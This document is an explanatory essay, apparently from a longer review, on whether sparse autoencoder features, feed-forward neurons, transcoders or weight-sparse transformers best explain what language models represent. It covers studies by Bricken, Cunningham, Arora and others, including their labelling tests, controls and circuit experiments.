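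The sparsity penalty can also favour a wrong description. A sentence about the date of a football match gives activations of 0.62 and 0. The correct description is "dates" at 1 and "football" at 1, a total of 2. But "songs" at 0.62 gives the same activations with less than a third of the penalty. Such coincidences should be rarer in a layer with hundreds of neurons, but the sparsest description of an activation is still not guaranteed to match what the model represents.

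### Features compared with neurons

Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the neurons' activations at 8 billion tokens. The SAEs had from 512 to 131,072 features, and the team analysed one with 4,096 most closely.

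One of those features responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. GPT-4's best labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL covered only about half of the inputs that made those neurons fire. This comparison is biased in the feature's favor, because the team deliberately chose features whose labels a program could check. Still, no single neuron came close to matching the feature. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part.

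To find out whether typical features were also easier to interpret, a member of the team rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations, not just the top. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning he couldn't form even a hypothesis about what a typical neuron represented. The sample was modest, with 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons. The team had also already excluded the 460 of the 4,096 features that never or almost never fired.

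Features also did better than neurons in an automated test. The team gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, a label for a feature or neuron and asked which tokens that feature or neuron would make more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, trained an SAE on a similar one-layer model and also found that many features were interpretable. Only about 4% of the features could each be explained by a single neuron, and another 4% by a group of two to ten neurons. Most features were spread over many neurons, so researchers looking at one neuron at a time would have missed them.

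In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied the hidden states of two Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They had GPT-4 label each feature and scored the labels much as OpenAI had done for neurons. The features scored much better than hidden-state coordinates, random directions and directions from two standard statistical methods. This advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one.

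The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five features in one layer's dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The feature that scored −0.11 was labeled "actions performed by a subject or object".

The two comparisons used different kinds of "neuron". Cunningham and colleagues compared features with hidden-state coordinates, which they found no more interpretable than random directions, in line with the BERT study. The Anthropic comparison used feed-forward neurons, which have a privileged basis, so it is a harder test for SAEs.

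It was unclear at first whether the method would work on large models. Bricken and colleagues estimated that for a layer of 10,000 neurons, an SAE with 100 times as many features as neurons would need about 20 billion parameters. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, picked out others for sycophantic praise and sarcastic praise. Network Dissection requires concepts to be annotated in advance, and few people would have thought to include these.

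### Did the earlier results cause the move?

DeepMind's deletion experiments appeared in 2018, the BERT study in 2021 and the first large SAE studies in 2023. The papers give limited support for the idea that researchers turned to features because single-neuron interpretations had failed, though the order of publication suggests it.

Cunningham and colleagues wanted to replace neurons because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things, and they considered superposition a likely cause. They also saw little reason to expect features to line up with hidden-state coordinates. They cite neither the DeepMind study nor the BERT study. Elhage and colleagues, who used toy models to argue for superposition, mention that work on interpretable neurons "has faced some skepticism". But their argument for looking beyond neurons starts from polysemantic neurons, not from experiments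 in which deleting a labelled neuron had little effect.

Anthropic's announcement of the 2023 results, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, comes closest to the older criticism in stating that individual neurons "do not have consistent relationships to network behavior". That claim could almost summarize the 2018 and 2021 findings, but the examples that follow describe what neurons respond to. One neuron responded to both citations and Korean text, and another to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

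The main ideas are also older than both results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the view that concepts need not align with single neurons to Paul Smolensky's 1986 work. Cunningham and colleagues trace their method to Olshausen and Field's 1997 research on the visual cortex. Other researchers had used similar methods on word representations before anyone applied them to transformers.

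Anthropic also used SAEs because it had failed to train models whose neurons each had a single meaning. The team tried forcing very few neurons to be active at once, even allowing only one at a time. This ruled out superposition, but individual neurons still had several meanings.

Bricken and colleagues show why training can favour a neuron with two meanings, using an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in A but can only narrow the next token to three options elsewhere, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model can narrow the next token to two options in every context, and its loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. The team concluded that it was better to leave the model as it was and extract the features afterwards.

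The lesson of the BERT study is easier to see in how researchers evaluate features. Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range of activations because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if you look only at their top examples. They also wanted labels to make sense on a diverse dataset. But they presented the sampling as a correction to their own earlier work, so the resemblance doesn't show that the BERT study influenced them. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) do cite the BERT study in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of methods for labelling parts of language models, as a warning that labels can only reflect concepts the data contains.

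The documented reason researchers stopped using neurons as the unit of analysis is therefore polysemanticity. The two earlier results may also have made them more willing to look for alternatives, but the papers that introduced SAEs don't say so.

### Do the labels generalize?

A neuron is part of the model no matter which text a researcher uses to study it. With an SAE, the training text determines which directions it learns as features, and the text used for labelling determines what people call them. If a concept never occurs in the training text, training does not reward the SAE for learning a direction for it.

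The number of features found for a concept also depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 features, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. In a larger dictionary, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics, so it is hard to treat any one dictionary as the true list of a model's concepts. The team answered that smaller dictionaries may summarise the same structure less finely, so a broad feature isn't wrong just because a larger dictionary would split it.

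Features seem to be more than accidents of a single training run. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same data from different starting weights, then trained an SAE on it. The activity of the new SAE's Arabic feature correlated at 0.91 with that of the original. This shows that the feature recurs when the data stays the same, but not that its label would hold on different data, where the label for neuron 221 in BERT failed.

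*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers still label features by looking at the inputs that activate them most or by changing the features and watching the model's output. The first method has the same weakness for features as for neurons, since its labels can describe strong activations well but weak ones poorly. When the Arabic feature's activation was above 5, 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script, but when it was barely active, only 25% were. Weak activations should matter less because they change the model's predictions less, but treating every activation above zero as a detection will produce many false alarms. Changing the language can also cause problems, as Karne's test in Serbian showed.

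A feature can also fail to fire on text that fits its label. The Arabic feature did not fire on the common prefix "al-", which means "the", because a different feature fired there. Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied a similar problem, which they called feature absorption.

The sparsity penalty can cause this even when the model represents both concepts cleanly. Suppose a model has one direction for "starts with S" and another, at right angles to it, for "snake". At the word "snake", both are present at strength 1. An SAE with a feature for each direction would have both active, for a total penalty of 2. But if the SAE's "snake" feature points halfway between the two directions, it can reproduce the same activations alone at a strength of 1.41. This lowers the penalty to 1.41, so training favours it. The "starts with S" feature then fires on "sand" and "silver" but not on "snake". Its top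 examples would all fit the label, so a researcher could discover the gap only by testing words beginning with S on which the feature does not fire.

Absorption is a flaw in the SAE and not necessarily in the model, so better SAE training may reduce it. Bussmann and colleagues (2025) proposed "Matryoshka" SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. The small dictionaries must reconstruct the activations on their own, so their general features are less likely to miss cases that more specific features also cover. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) proposes a different change to training.

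### Can a meaningless network have interpretable features?

An SAE might find patterns that come from the text rather than from what the model has learned. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their trained transformer, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Claude then wrote labels for the features and used them to predict activations. The median score was higher for these features than for the trained model's.

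This is because many features of the shuffled model responded to one particular token, such as "file", wherever it appeared. A label for such a feature is easy to write and predicts its activity almost perfectly. The input tokens still differ from one another after the shuffling, so an SAE can find them even if the model has learned nothing. Among features that responded to more than one token, the trained model's features scored higher, and the shuffled model's features looked much like ordinary polysemantic neurons.

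Heap and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in Pythia models with up to seven billion parameters, where automated scores did not distinguish trained networks from randomly initialised ones. A high score therefore shows that a feature follows a describable pattern in the text, but not that the model learned the pattern. The BERT study's results with random directions had raised a similar doubt about patterns people find in top-activating sentences.

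The best reply to this criticism is to test how features affect the model's output as well as what activates them. When Claude judged which tokens a feature would promote, its median accuracy was 74% for the trained model's features and 50%, or chance, for those of the model with shuffled weights. The results differed because shuffling had destroyed any sensible connection between a feature and the next word.

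### Do the features matter?

The SAEs in these studies learn only from a layer's activations and receive no information about how the model uses them. If changing a feature affects the output as its label predicts, that is therefore independent evidence for the label.

When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed activation, the model's continuation changed to match the feature's label. Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that responds to apostrophes, and the score dropped most for the token "s", which often follows an apostrophe, as in "let's".

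These features pass a test that many labelled neurons failed. However, the Arabic feature came from a one-layer model, where a feature affects the output almost directly. In a deeper model, later layers can transform or compensate for a change. Holding a feature at its maximum on unrelated text is also unusual and may exaggerate how much the model normally depends on it, as may Antverg and Belinkov's large shifts to BERT's gender neurons.

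A broader test is to replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how well the model works. In the Anthropic experiment, this raised the loss 21% as much as setting the whole feed-forward layer to zero would. The team described this as recovering 79% of the layer's contribution, and the largest dictionary recovered up to 94.5%.

The team considered these percentages overestimates, because removing the entire layer may be an especially poor baseline. They also reported that a transformer trained from scratch with a small feed-forward layer could reach similar values. Cunningham and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. Replacing the hidden states at one layer of the smaller Pythia model raised perplexity from 25 to 40, so the model was using information that the features did not capture.

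Features have also done poorly in some practical comparisons. Feldhus and Kopf cite 2025 results from Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in which SAEs did worse than linear probes. Arora and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues as evidence that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform SAEs.

A probe has an advantage in such a comparison because researchers can train it on labeled examples of the concept they want to detect, such as requests for medical advice. An SAE is trained without labels, so it might spread the concept over several features or include it in a broader one. The comparison shows that a probe is often the better tool for a known task, but it doesn't show that the SAE's features play no role in the model's computation.

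Defenders of SAEs can also reply that a probe finds only what someone has decided to look for, while an SAE may reveal a concept nobody expected. This is a good argument for using SAEs to generate ideas, but it is less relevant to monitoring a known risk. Anyone building such a monitor should compare both methods on new kinds of data, since probes often lose accuracy there too.

It is also difficult to explain how one feature produces another. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) points out that SAE features typically combine very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing a feature through a feed-forward layer can involve nearly the whole layer. The paper's alternative is the transcoder, a wider layer that imitates the original with few units active at once. Researchers can then follow connections between those units, but they are studying an imitation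 and have to check that it behaves like the original.

### A partial return to neurons

Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Many earlier comparisons used the output of a feed-forward block, which is a mixture of its neurons' activations and has no privileged basis. The team instead used the neurons' activations directly.

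They looked for circuits, meaning small sets of units that are enough to produce a particular behaviour. One task was to make a verb agree with its subject. Llama 3.1, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, reads "The parents" and should prefer "are" to "is". The team estimated how much each neuron contributed to this preference, chose those with the largest estimates, fixed all the others at their average activations, and measured how much of the preference remained. They called this measure faithfulness:

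faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with everything fixed) / (normal preference − preference with everything fixed)

For example, suppose the model normally scores "are" 4 points higher than "is", and the difference is 0 when every unit is fixed at its average. If the difference is 3.6 with only the circuit active, faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. A complementary test fixes the circuit's units at their averages and leaves the rest active. If the difference then falls to 0.4, the remaining units can produce only a tenth of the normal preference, so they can't substitute for the circuit. Testing the neurons as a group avoids the problem of redundancy.

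About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of SAE features and about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the coordinates of the block's output. Part of the improvement came from a better way of estimating each neuron's contribution. Results on two of Google's Gemma models also supported the team's conclusions.

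The comparison with SAEs is imperfect because the team used existing SAEs trained on the block's output rather than on the neurons' activations. A better SAE might produce smaller circuits. But neurons are part of the model, so a circuit of neurons has no reconstruction error.

Finding a small circuit shows that some neurons matter, but their labels could still be wrong, so the team tested the labels on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Of the 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer, "Austin", they selected 23 with particularly meaningful machine-written labels. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the neurons' activity altered the model's top answer in a way that matched the label. When the team suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for instance, the model named the capital of a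 different state.

Arora and colleagues varied the activity of one neuron with a label about state capitals on all 50 questions in their dataset. In most cases, varying this neuron alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state. Huang and colleagues had found no task on which changing a single neuron in GPT-2 XL changed the answer as expected. The main difference may be that Arora and colleagues first found neurons that affected the answer and then read their labels, while Huang and colleagues started from the labels.

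The 23 neurons are a favourable selection, because the team chose them for their labels and left out the other 234. All 50 questions also had the same form, so the experiment doesn't show what the neuron does in other kinds of text. Arora and colleagues acknowledged that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the automatic labels need to improve.

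OpenAI has also tried to train models whose neurons are easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Anthropic's earlier attempt limited how many neurons could be active at once, but each neuron could still combine inputs from many sources. In OpenAI's models, each neuron has fewer inputs to combine, and researchers have fewer paths to examine.

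The OpenAI team chose several simple tasks and, for each one, removed as much of the model as it could while keeping the model able to do the task. The remaining circuits often contained neurons and hidden-state coordinates that corresponded to natural concepts, with a few connections that were easy to interpret. But making the weights sparser made the models less capable. In the Alignment Forum post *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the team described its main goal as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3 from 2020. The team had only preliminary results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones.

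These projects have not replaced SAEs. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (October 2026) cites recent studies that use SAE features to strengthen refusals, remove knowledge from models and improve search. Researchers in 2026 therefore work with several kinds of unit, including neurons, SAE features and transcoder units. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing every new dictionary method with feed-forward neurons, which need no extra training.
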